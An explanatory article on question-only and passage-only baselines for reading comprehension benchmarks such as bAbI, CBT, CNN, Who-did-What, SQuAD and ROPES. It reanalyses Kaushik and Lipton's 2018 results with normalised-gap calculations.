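# Reading comprehension baselines without the question or the passage, and what their scores say about benchmark difficulty

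## Reading comprehension benchmarks and baselines that hide part of the input

A reading comprehension benchmark measures how well a computer system answers questions about texts it reads. Each item consists of a passage, a question and a reference answer, which the reader should be able to find in the passage. The system receives the passage and the question, and a scoring rule compares its answer with the reference answer.

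Reading comprehension benchmarks are designed on the assumption that answering requires both the passage and the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, pointed out that for many benchmarks nobody had reported how well a system could do while ignoring one of the two. Researchers can measure this with a partial-input baseline, a system scored on the same test with part of the input withheld. A question-only baseline gets no usable passage, a passage-only baseline gets no usable question, and a choices-only baseline gets only the answer options of a multiple-choice item. Researchers compare these baselines with a full-input model, which gets everything the task provides. When Kaushik and Lipton built question-only and passage-only baselines for five popular benchmarks, some came close to the full-input model and others fell far behind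 it.

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) treats reading comprehension as estimating P(a | p, q), the probability of an answer a given a passage p and a question q. A question-only baseline estimates P(a | q), and a passage-only baseline estimates P(a | p). If the assumption that answering requires both p and q holds, someone who knows only one of them has to guess.

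### Formats and scores

Reading comprehension benchmarks use four answer formats. In a cloze question, the system restores a word or name that was removed from a sentence. In span extraction, it copies a stretch of words from the passage. In multiple choice, it picks from a fixed set of options, and in free text, it writes the answer itself. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the last three as the usual formulations. Most cloze benchmarks come with a list of candidates, so in practice they work much like multiple choice.

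Accuracy, the share of items with the right answer, is enough for cloze and multiple choice. Spans need more tolerance, because two careful readers may mark slightly different stretches of text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, therefore report two numbers. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that agree word for word with one of the reference answers, after punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" drop out. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, then

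F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Two human answers to one SQuAD question are "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter is the prediction and the longer is the reference, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4 (ignoring "the"), so F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero. When a question has several reference answers, its score is the highest F1 among them, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

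Chance level is the expected score from guessing at random among the allowed answers. It is 25% for questions with four options and close to zero when the answer is a span of text from the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured 1.3% exact match and 4.3% F1 for random guessing, even though they limited the guesses to grammatical phrases.

### How six benchmarks came about

Six benchmarks recur in this literature. How their makers built them matters because dataset construction is the source of artifacts, which are patterns that can be used to predict the answer without the intended skill.

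In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) used a program to generate the bAbI dataset. The program simulates people and objects moving around a small world, and a simple grammar turns the events into sentences ("Mary travelled to the office") and questions ("Where is Mary?"). bAbI has 20 tasks, each meant to test a single skill, and a vocabulary of about 150 words.

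Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, built each question in the Children's Book Test (CBT) from 21 consecutive sentences of a children's book. The first 20 sentences are the passage. One word is removed from the 21st, and the system must pick it from ten candidates. Separate subsets cover named entities, common nouns, verbs and prepositions.

Hermann and colleagues built CNN/Daily Mail from news articles that the two outlets had published with bullet-point summaries. They turned the bullet points into cloze questions by removing one entity at a time. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) lists 380,000 training questions from CNN and 879,000 from the Daily Mail. Hermann and colleagues also replaced every name with a code such as "ent212" and reshuffled the codes each time an item was loaded. They did this because they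 had noticed that a language model could complete a headline about a bra that helps to "beat breast X" without the article.

Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) built each Who-did-What item from two articles on the same events. They made the question by deleting a person's name from the first sentence of a newspaper article, then used a search engine to find the second article, which became the passage. The answer choices are people named in the passage. The team also removed about half of the items to lower the scores of four simple rules, such as picking the person the passage names most often.

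To build SQuAD, crowdworkers read paragraphs from Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about each one and highlighted the answers in the text. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles.

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built RACE from English exams that teachers in China had written for pupils aged 12 to 18. It contains nearly 28,000 passages and 100,000 four-option questions.

### Where the check came from

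Reading comprehension researchers borrowed the practice of hiding part of the input from two related tasks. In visual question answering, a system answers questions about a photograph. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, trained a model on the questions without the images. It reached 48.2%, against 60.4% for the best full-input model and 27.4% for answering "yes" every time. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures and rarely asked about things that were not there, so answering "yes" scored 87% on questions that began "Do you see a". In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, classified the hypotheses of SNLI, a large crowdsourced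 dataset, with 67.0% accuracy without the premises, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction had often used words like "nobody" and "never". Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test at about the same time on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. The method is still in use. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that items written by language models also contain clues to their labels, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "nobody" and "never" among the words that signal contradiction.

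### The recipe

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps.

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every example in the training set and in the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

A model trained from scratch on partial input can find regularities in what remains, but how many it finds depends on the learner. On SNLI hypotheses alone, a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words, scored 64% in *Hypothesis-only Biases*. An off-the-shelf text classifier used by Gururangan and colleagues scored 67.0%, and a recurrent network trained by Poliak and colleagues scored 69.0%. Classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 70.1% in Feng and colleagues' experiments and 72% in *Hypothesis-only Biases*.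 The versions of the data may differ slightly, but the stronger models clearly scored higher. A partial-input score is therefore a floor, because a stronger learner may extract more from the same fragment. Feng and colleagues conclude that a high score reveals a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the intended skill, while a low score proves much less.

A benchmark with only a test set has no separate data for training a baseline. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), which deals with questions about images, divides the test questions into folds and trains the baseline on some folds to answer the others. Questions about the same scene share regularities that a model can exploit if it trains on some of them and answers the rest. Keeping each scene within a single fold lowered one baseline's score on the benchmark VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8. In a reading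 test, the corresponding precaution would be to keep all questions on one passage in the same fold.

### Ways of hiding the input

The simplest way to hide part of the input is to delete it. Poliak and colleagues started from a network that encodes a premise and a hypothesis, and kept only the part that encodes the hypothesis. Deletion works when the label exists independently of the missing text. It fails when the model answers by selecting a place in the passage, because deleting the passage removes every possible answer. Deletion also changes the architecture, which may account for part of any difference in score.

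Kaushik and Lipton wanted to keep each architecture unchanged, so they corrupted the data. To remove the information in the question, they assigned questions to passages at random while keeping each passage paired with its own answer. The model still receives a well-formed question from the same dataset, but the question is unrelated to the answer, so the best the model can do in training is learn to ignore it.

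For datasets where the answer must come from the passage, they removed the passage's information by replacing it with random gibberish and inserting the candidate answers at random positions. SQuAD has no candidate list, so they inserted the answers to all the relevant questions in random order and filled the gaps with random words. The model still receives the possible answers, so a question-only score under this scheme is strictly a score for the question plus an unmarked list of possible answers. The scheme removes everything else the original passage revealed about those answers, including their positions in the text.

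Gibberish may also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises this concern about image classifiers, because a model trained on images with some pixels removed can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Similarly, a phrase of ordinary English among random words might stand out as a likely answer. Randomly reassigning questions avoids this problem because every question is a real one.

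Voiding the question also limits the score a model can reach when several questions share a passage. SQuAD has 107,785 questions on 23,215 paragraphs, or about 4.6 per paragraph. A model that cannot tell those questions apart can do no better than give one answer per paragraph. If the answers all differ, its expected exact match is at most about 22%, however well it reads. A passage-only score of 15% on such a test would be about two-thirds of that maximum. Multiple-choice tests have no such cap as long as the model receives the options, because the options change from question to question.

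Schlegel and colleagues include a wider range of methods in the same category, such as masking, dropping or shuffling individual words. These methods damage the text without removing all of it.

### Retraining, hiding at test time, and prompting

A researcher can also take a model trained on the full input and blank out the passage only during testing. This is an ablation, the removal of one part of an input or model to see how far the score falls. It takes less compute than retraining, but it measures how much the trained model relies on the passage rather than how well a model can learn to answer without it.

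Most of the thinking on the difference between deleting input with and without retraining comes from work on image classifiers. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a procedure called "remove and retrain", in which one deletes the supposedly important parts of every image and trains the classifier again. Without the second training run, as *BASED-XAI* (2022) restates the argument, a drop in performance could mean either that the deleted part carried information or that the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the same difficulty: replacing a feature with zeros, averages or noise can produce an input unlike any the model met in training. Retraining removes this mismatch, but as *GANMEX* (2020) observes, it also means that one is studying the dataset rather than one particular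 model.

Suppose that the questions in a reading test always give away the answers, and that the passages also state them plainly. A model trained on both may well learn to copy from the passage, in which case its score collapses when the passages are blanked at test time. A model retrained on the questions alone still scores close to 100%, which shows that the test can be solved without reading the passages. The collapse shows that the first model relied on the passages, not that the test requires them. For the same reason, a high question-only score cannot show that a full-input model ignores its passages. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* makes the related point that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may hold up until the last of them is removed.

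A third procedure is to prompt a large language model with the question but not the passage, without fine-tuning it on the benchmark. Without that fine-tuning, the model may miss artifacts that a retrained baseline would exploit, such as a tendency for long options to be correct. But it may answer correctly using facts learned in earlier training, or because its training data included the test item or its source text, which researchers call contamination. It may also decline to answer because the passage is missing, which ordinary scoring rules count as an error.

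Prompting can thus give a higher or lower score than retraining on the same items, for largely unrelated reasons. Poliak and colleagues distinguished background knowledge about the world from statistical irregularities learned from the data. Using background knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, even if it goes against the spirit of the task, but relying on the irregularities is harder to defend. A small retrained network mostly picks up the irregularities, while a prompted language model draws heavily on background knowledge.

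### Reference points

A partial-input score means little without other scores on the same test for comparison. The table gives four comparison scores for five of the benchmarks. It omits bAbI because each of that benchmark's 20 tasks has its own scores. The frequency rule picks the candidate that occurs most often in the passage.

| Benchmark | Chance | Frequency rule | Best system in the paper that introduced it | Humans |
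|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, named entities | 10% | 33.5% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| CNN | at least 4% | 33.2% | 63.8% | about 75% |
| Who-did-What | 32% | 33% | 65% | 84% |
| SQuAD, exact match | 1.3% | – | 40.4% | 77.0% |
| RACE | 24.9% | – | 44.1% | 73.3% |

When test items have different numbers of choices, chance accuracy is the average of one divided by the number of choices for each item. Onishi and colleagues give a chance level of 32% for the Who-did-What test set. This is higher than the 29% obtained by dividing one by the average number of choices, 3.4, because many items have only two choices.

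A majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, is a stricter standard than chance. In the verb subset of CBT, Hill and colleagues scored 37.3%, nearly four times the chance level, by choosing whichever candidate was most frequent in the training books, without using the passage or the sentence with the gap. A question-only baseline has learned something from the question only if it beats this score. The frequency rule in the table differs because it uses the passage and ignores the question. It is therefore a primitive passage-only baseline, and it is right a third of the time on CNN.

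The best published system is also a useful comparison, because it shows what researchers counted as progress at the time. On a dataset called SPR, Poliak and colleagues' model scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published result with both sentences was 80.6%. The partial-input model should be compared separately with a full-input model, ideally one with the same architecture and training, so that the input is the only difference.

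Human scores mean different things on different benchmarks. Hill and colleagues had 15 native speakers answer a tenth of the test questions, while Onishi and colleagues used two annotators and 100 questions. The SQuAD score comes from treating one crowdworker's answer as a prediction and comparing it with the answers of others, so disagreement over where a phrase ends lowers the human score. On RACE, crowdworkers scored 73.3%. The paper also reports a ceiling of 94.5%, which is the share of questions that Lai and colleagues judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer key, rather than a score from people taking the test.

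### The normalised gap

To compare benchmarks with different chance levels, one can ask what share of a full-input model's advantage over guessing the partial-input baseline also achieves:

normalised gap = (partial − chance) / (full − chance)

A ratio of 0 means the baseline does no better than guessing, and a ratio of 1 means the hidden part of the input added nothing to the score. The ratio exceeds 1 if the baseline beats the full-input model.

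A hypothetical test has 400 questions with four options each, so chance accuracy is 25%. A full-input model answers 340 correctly, or 85%, and a question-only baseline answers 220, or 55%. The normalised gap is (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 30/60, or 0.5.

One way to interpret that figure is to assume that a system solves some questions and picks answers to the rest at random, getting a quarter of those right. A question-only baseline that solves 160 of 400 questions would get another 60 right by chance, for a total of 220. A full-input model that solves 320 would get another 20 right by chance, for a total of 340. The baseline solves half as many questions as the full-input model, which matches the formula's result. Under this assumption, 40% of the test (160 of 400 questions) is answerable without the passage, rather than half.

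On a two-option test, where chance is 50%, the same 55% gives a normalised gap of only 5/35, or 0.14, if the full-input model again scores 85%. Small differences from chance may also be noise. On 400 four-option questions, the standard error of guessing is about 2.2 percentage points, so a passage-only baseline at 28% cannot be distinguished from guessing, even though its normalised gap would be 0.05.

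If the correct answers are unevenly spread, the majority baseline should replace chance in both places. In the image-question results of Goyal and colleagues, the language-only model closes 63% of the gap between the score for always answering "yes" and that of the best system. It closes 77% of the gap between the same floor and the full-input model that shares its architecture, which scored 54.4%. The 77% figure better isolates the contribution of the image, while the 63% figure is a better measure of how far the best system of the day had moved beyond language alone.

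Lai and colleagues used a simpler measure to compare RACE with other benchmarks. They took a method that only matches words between question, option and passage, and divided its gain over chance by the chance level. The result was about 29% on RACE, 50% on Who-did-What and 92% on the common nouns of CBT, which made CBT look the most open to word matching. The normalised gap can also be applied to this method, even though it gets the full input. With the Gated-Attention Reader, the strongest system in their comparison, as the full-input model, the gap is 0.38 for RACE, 0.41 for Who-did-What and 0.16 for CBT. The order changes because chance on CBT is only about 10%, so a gain of nine points is almost as large as chance itself. But the RACE figure is high partly because the reader scored only 44.1%. If the full-input model scored 90%, the figure for the same word matcher would drop from 0.38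 to 0.11.

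## Models trained without the question or without the passage

Kaushik and Lipton took three neural architectures that had done well on reading comprehension and trained each on intact data, on data with uninformative questions, and on data with uninformative passages. They covered the bAbI, CBT, CNN, Who-did-What and SQuAD benchmarks. How each architecture finds an answer affects how far one can trust its scores.

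### The three architectures

For bAbI and CBT, the study used a key-value memory network, which stores the passage in a set of memory slots. In the design from *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016), each slot has a key, which the network matches against the question, and a value, which it uses to produce the answer. The network searches its memory several times (three in this study) and refines its query after each search. For bAbI, keys and values both hold the passage's words without their order. For CBT, each key holds the five-word window around a candidate answer, and the value is that candidate.

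For CNN, Who-did-What and two subsets of CBT, they used the gated attention reader, which Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*. A recurrent network turns each word of the passage into a vector. For each of these words, the model computes a summary vector of the question that gives most weight to the question words most relevant to it, then multiplies the word's vector by this summary element by element. After several rounds, the model assigns a probability to every position in the passage and scores each candidate by adding up the probabilities of the positions where it occurs. This sum favours candidates that occur often in the passage, so a passage-only version of the reader has something like a frequency rule built in.

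Kaushik and Lipton used QANet for SQuAD. Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018) built QANet without recurrent networks, using convolutions to relate neighbouring words and self-attention to relate distant ones. Their best single model, trained with extra data made by machine translation, reached 84.6 F1 on the SQuAD test set. Kaushik and Lipton's version reached 79.1 F1 when given both the question and the passage.

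As described above, the passage-only models received random questions, and the question-only models received gibberish containing the possible answers. On bAbI, where the answer need not come from the passage, the question-only models received a randomised passage instead.

### bAbI

| Task | Full input | Question-only | Passage-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Single supporting fact | 100% | 18% | 53% |
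| 2 Two supporting facts | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 3 Three supporting facts | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| 4 Two-argument relations | 100% | 22% | 59% |
| 5 Three-argument relations | 99% | 34% | 31% |
| 6 Yes/no questions | 100% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 Counting | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| 8 Lists and sets | 97% | 34% | 79% |
| 9 Simple negation | 99% | 64% | 63% |
| 10 Indefinite knowledge | 98% | 44% | 47% |
| 11 Basic coreference | 94% | 17% | 71% |
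| 12 Conjunction | 100% | 15% | 74% |
| 13 Compound coreference | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| 14 Time reasoning | 96% | 18% | 50% |
| 15 Basic deduction | 100% | 34% | 64% |
| 16 Basic induction | 48% | 26% | 47% |
| 17 Positional reasoning | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| 18 Size reasoning | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| 19 Path finding | 30% | 10% | 21% |
| 20 Agent's motivations | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Average | 86.9% | 35.0% | 61.7% |

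On most tasks, models score far higher with only the passage than with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton count 14 tasks on which passage-only models exceed 50%, although their table shows 13 above that mark and one, time reasoning, exactly on it. On tasks with yes/no answers, guessing gets about half the questions right, so exceeding 50% means little. The passage-only score of 53% on size reasoning is close to guessing. On simple negation, the two baselines score 64% and 63%, as expected if both had learned only which answer is more common. Excluding these two tasks leaves 11 on which a passage-only score above 50% is surprising.

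Weston and colleagues counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy. The passage-only model passes task 20 and falls one point short on task 13.

In a sample story from task 13, Daniel and Sandra go to the office and then to the garden, after which Sandra and John go to the kitchen and then to the hallway. The answer to "Where is Daniel?" is the garden, but the answer to "Where is John?" is the hallway. A model that does not see the question can be right 94% of the time only if the stories usually leave one likely answer. Perhaps the questions tend to be about whoever moved last, but Kaushik and Lipton do not say what pattern the model learned.

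In task 20, people get hungry and go to the kitchen. One question asks where a hungry person will go (the kitchen), and another asks why someone went there (because they were hungry). To score 100% without the question, a model must infer from the story which kind of question comes next.

Task 18, which tests whether one object fits inside another, has the opposite weakness. The question-only model scores 91%, against 93% for the full-input model. This is probably because objects keep roughly the same relative sizes from story to story, so a model can learn from the training questions that chocolate fits in a suitcase. A recurrent network that Weston and colleagues trained on both stories and questions scored only 52%. It apparently failed to learn this shortcut, possibly because 1,000 training examples were too few.

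### When less input gives a higher score

On task 3, the passage-only model beats the full-input model by 60% to 39%. This cannot mean that the questions are harmful in themselves. Suppose g is the most accurate rule for answering from the passage p alone. A system that also receives the question q can ignore q and apply g, which gives it the same accuracy. The best rule for the full input is therefore at least as good:

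max over f of P(f(p, q) = a) ≥ max over g of P(g(p) = a).

If a model trained on the full input scores far below one trained without the question or the passage, it did not learn a rule that was available in its input. Its training may have stalled, or it may have fitted accidental patterns in the additional input. A small gap can also be noise in the test set.

Other results on bAbI confirm that training was the problem. In *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), a related network that ignored word order scored 29% on task 3, and a version with better sentence representations and training scored 78%. Weston and colleagues' best network scored 100%, though its training data also labeled the sentences that contained the relevant facts. The 60% scored without the question is still high, but competent models given the full input score higher.

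The same applies to task 16, where Kaushik and Lipton report that the passage-only model matches the full-input model, at 47% against 48%. *End-To-End Memory Networks* also reports 48% on this task for a network that ignored word order, and 98% when training started with a simplified, mostly linear version of that network. Kaushik and Lipton's full-input model had therefore probably got stuck in training. They found that the passage-only model matched or beat the full-input model on four tasks (3, 13, 16 and 20), but this remains true against a well-trained full-input model only on tasks 13 and 20.

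### The Children's Book Test

The next table gives the results on the other four benchmarks and the normalised gap for each baseline. Chance is 10% for CBT, 3.8% for CNN (one in 26, because a passage has 26 entities on average), 32% for Who-did-What and 1.3% exact match for SQuAD.

| Benchmark and model | Full input | Question-only | Passage-only | Gap, question-only | Gap, passage-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
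| CBT named entities, memory network | 35.0% | 29.1% | 24.1% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| CBT common nouns, memory network | 37.6% | 32.4% | 24.4% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CBT verbs, memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| CBT prepositions, memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| CBT named entities, gated reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| CBT common nouns, gated reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
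| CNN, gated reader | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Who-did-What, gated reader | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed training set, gated reader | 69.1% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD exact match, QANet | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% | –0.01 | 0.14 |

As Kaushik and Lipton write, the question-only memory network comes close to its accuracy with the full input on named entities and common nouns, but that accuracy is poor. On named entities, the memory network scores 35.0% with the full input, while the gated reader scores 74.9%. Picking the candidate that the passage mentions most often already gives 33.5%, and two memory networks that Hill and colleagues had built three years earlier reached 49.3% and 66.6%. Because Kaushik and Lipton's memory network barely uses the passage, it would lose little accuracy without it, whatever the passage contained.

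Such a weak yardstick distorts the result in both directions. It overstates the share of the task that the question covers, with a normalised gap of 0.76 where the gated reader gives 0.63. But it also understates how much the question gives away in absolute terms, because the gated reader answers 50.6% of the named-entity items without the passage, and the memory network only 29.1%. The better pair of models therefore makes CBT look less broken by one measure and easier by the other. (Kaushik and Lipton print a difference of 17.5 points between the gated reader's full and question-only scores on named entities, but the scores themselves differ by 24.3.)

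On verbs and prepositions, the question-only memory network beats the full-input one by 3.2 and 1.7 points. By the same argument as for task 3, these reversals reflect training or chance. The passage still hardly matters for these words, and the better evidence comes from Hill and colleagues. Their recurrent language model scored 81.3% on verbs from the question alone and 81.8% with the passage as well. On prepositions it scored 80.2% without the passage and 79.1% with it. These scores are over 20 points higher than any of the memory network's, yet the passage makes almost no difference to them. This makes sense, since the words around a gap usually determine whether "on" or "at" belongs there.

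Kaushik and Lipton also note that question-only models can outperform 16 of the 19 named-entity results in Hill and colleagues' paper. The gated reader's 50.6% is below only the best memory network's score and two human scores, one with the passage and one without. Several of the 17 automatic methods are simple counting rules or question-only models, but others are recurrent networks and memory networks that had the whole passage.

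### Is the last sentence enough?

Each CBT passage has 20 sentences. To check whether the test requires reading at length, Kaushik and Lipton used another version of the memory network, which stores one sentence per slot. They compared its accuracy when given the full passage with its accuracy when given only the last sentence, which comes directly before the question.

| CBT subset | Complete passage | Last sentence only |
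|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common nouns | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verbs | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Prepositions | 34.1% | 37.9% |

Kaushik and Lipton conclude in their published abstract that only the last sentence is needed for accurate prediction. The table does not support this for common nouns, where using only the last sentence lowers accuracy by 6.8 points, about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Accuracy on verbs falls by 3.8 points. In an earlier version of the abstract, they make the milder claim that the last sentence allows "comparably accurate" prediction, which fits three of the four subsets.

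On named entities the two scores are practically equal, but both are more than ten points below the frequency rule, which needs the whole passage to count names. The first 19 sentences therefore contain useful information that this model failed to use. Hill and colleagues had already found that storing whole sentences works poorly on this test. Their model scored 31.8% on named entities that way, against 49.3% when each slot held a short window around a candidate. Showing that one sentence is enough would require giving the last sentence alone to a model that does well on the whole passage, such as the gated reader.

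### CNN and Who-did-What

CNN and Who-did-What both draw on news articles, but only Who-did-What leaves the names in place. The passage-only gated reader scores 52.2% on Who-did-What, within 15 points of its full-input score of 67.0%. On CNN it scores 38.3%, almost 40 points below its full-input score of 77.8%. Kaushik and Lipton conclude that CNN is the most carefully designed of the cloze benchmarks they tested, even though earlier work found that a classifier with eight hand-built features could beat many neural networks on it.

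Part of the difference comes from the number of candidates, since guessing is right 32% of the time on Who-did-What and about 4% of the time on CNN. The normalised gap for the passage-only reader is 0.58 on Who-did-What (0.61 if chance is estimated as one divided by the average of 3.5 candidates) and 0.47 on CNN. CNN still comes out ahead, but by much less than in the raw scores. For the question-only reader, the normalised gaps are nearly equal, at 0.28 on Who-did-What and 0.29 on CNN, even though the raw scores are 41.8% and 25.6%.

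Normalising also changes the order of the benchmarks. Subtracting the better of the two baselines from the full score makes Who-did-What look the most exposed, at 14.8 points, followed by CBT common nouns at 16.7 and CBT named entities at 24.3. By normalised gap, common nouns are the most exposed at 0.72, followed by named entities at 0.63 and Who-did-What at 0.58. CNN is the least exposed cloze benchmark by both measures.

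The choice of full-input model also affects the passage-only gap. Kaushik and Lipton's full scores of 67.0% and 69.1% on Who-did-What equal two of the scores Dhingra and colleagues published for the gated reader. Dhingra and colleagues reached 71.2% and 72.6% by adding a marker for whether each passage word also occurs in the question. Measured against 71.2%, the gap falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

On CNN, a preference for frequent entities can explain most of the passage-only score. Picking the most frequent entity scores 33.2%, and the gated reader's design already favours frequent candidates. On Who-did-What, this preference should no longer help, because Onishi and colleagues filtered the questions until the most-frequent-person rule fell from 61% to 33% and the first-person rule from 60% to 32%. Yet the passage-only reader beat both these rules and five methods that Onishi and colleagues had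 tested with the question and the passage, which scored between 46% and 52%. The filter only ensured that none of four specific rules did better than guessing, so a trained network could still find other regularities or combine weak ones.

Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models memorise attributes of particular people. In one of Onishi and colleagues' sample questions, the Chilean president Eduardo Frei will hand over his mandate to a person whose name is left blank, and the choices are Augusto Pinochet, Jack Straw and Ricardo Lagos. Anyone who has learned from other articles that Lagos was elected to succeed Frei can answer without the passage.

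The relaxed training set offers some support for this. It contains about 186,000 questions instead of 128,000 because Onishi and colleagues filtered it less strictly, while the test set stayed the same. Training on it raised the question-only score from 41.8% to 50.0% and slightly lowered the passage-only score. More training questions mean more exposure to names, which would help a model that relies on knowing who people are. The test questions come from later articles than the training questions, so the model could not simply have remembered the events, but it could have learned lasting facts about people. The looser filter could also have contributed to the higher question-only score. Kaushik and Lipton could have tested the suspicion directly by replacing the names in Who-did-What with codes and retraining both baselines, but they did not.

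### SQuAD

On SQuAD, QANet scores 79.1 F1 with the full input, but only 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task based on this evidence, though later work raised objections to this view.

The question-only score is weak evidence because the model had to find its answer in gibberish. With about 4.6 questions per paragraph, a model that had learned only to recognise the inserted answers and picked one at random would have scored around 22% exact match. QANet scored 0.6%, which is below the 1.3% measured for random guessing in SQuAD's real paragraphs. So the model did not learn to locate the possible answers, let alone match them to the question. A network built to relate words to their surroundings is likely to fail on a text without meaningful surroundings, however much the question reveals.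 The experiment cannot separate that failure from a real need for the passage.

Given only the passage, QANet scored 10.9% exact match on SQuAD, half the ceiling of about 22% for a passage-only model. It was therefore fairly good at predicting a phrase that somebody would ask about. Its score was low largely because SQuAD has several questions per paragraph, and a model that can't see the question gives the same answer to all of them.

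Later work suggests that models can score higher than 14.8 F1 without the question. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested BERT-based models on several datasets after cutting the test questions to their first half, their first word or nothing. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, the model kept up to 68% of its normal F1 with only the first word and up to 44% with no question. The study also tested a simple rule that answers with the first person's name in the passage. This rule reached 33–35% of the trained model's F1 on both SQuAD and Natural Questions, while Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only QANet reached 19% of its full-input score. The comparison is loose because the later study included questions that the passage does not answer, and the rule may get credit for leaving those blank when it finds no name.

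### What Kaushik and Lipton recommended

Kaushik and Lipton ask the makers of new datasets to publish baselines that show how necessary the question and the passage each are. They ask the same of researchers who propose a new model for an existing dataset. Many of these researchers credit their gains to a better way of matching the question with the passage. Without a passage-only score for the new model, readers cannot tell whether it matches the two better or only guesses better from the passage. The gated reader's final step, for example, gives frequent candidates higher scores regardless of the question.

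They also recommend testing how much of the passage a model needs, as they did with the last sentence of CBT. Based on their own results, this test is useful only if the model is good enough to benefit from the rest of the passage.

Cloze datasets also call for caution because a program can generate them in bulk, so one may be published and used in many follow-up studies before anyone spends much time reading its questions. This lack of scrutiny is a plausible explanation for weak benchmarks, but the results do not divide neatly between cloze and other datasets. CNN is a cloze dataset and held up comparatively well. The clearest failures are in bAbI, which is also program-generated but is not a cloze dataset.

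Kaushik and Lipton end by speculating about incentives. They suggest that a paper introducing a dataset may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out unflattering baselines. Reviewers also like new architectures, so a paper with an appealing but untested explanation of why its model works may do better than one whose careful ablations undermine the explanation. They stress that they do not mean to blame the creators of earlier datasets, some of whom had reported unflattering scores. Hill and colleagues published question-only scores for CBT, and Onishi and colleagues published the scores of their four rules before and after filtering.

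### ROPES

A year later, *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ROPES benchmark and reported such a baseline for it. ROPES has 14,322 questions about applying what one has read to a new case, each based on two texts. The first is a background passage from a science textbook or Wikipedia that explains a cause and its effect, for example that pollination by animals fertilises flowers more efficiently than pollination by wind. The second is a short situation written by a crowdworker, in this example describing two kinds of flowers, one pollinated by wind and the other by animals. The reader must say which kind is fertilised more efficiently, or whether one kind is fertilised more or less efficiently than the other.

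Lin and colleagues encouraged crowdworkers to write questions in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. A model that ignores the difference gets one of the two wrong. They also had different workers write the training and test questions, because a few workers had written many of the questions and models had scored well by learning those workers' habits.

The researchers looked for artifacts by running RoBERTa, a pretrained language model related to BERT, with and without the background passage. The model received the situation and the question in both cases.

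| Model | Development F1 | Test F1 | Test exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base, full input | 53.5 | 45.5 | 35.8 |
| RoBERTa base, no background | 59.3 | 46.1 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa large, full input | 70.2 | 61.1 | 55.4 |
| RoBERTa large, no background | 55.2 | 60.4 | 53.6 |
| Humans | – | 89.0 | 82.7 |

On the test set, removing the background lowers the large model's F1 by 0.7 points and raises the base model's by 0.6. These small differences are weak evidence that the background is unnecessary, because neither model does much better than guessing even with it. Most questions have two sensible answers, so picking one of them at random would give an exact match of around 50%. The large model scores 55.4% with the background and 53.6% without it, and the base model does worse than guessing either way. A normalised gap would be unreliable here because it would divide one difference of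 a few points by another, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points on this test of 1,710 questions.

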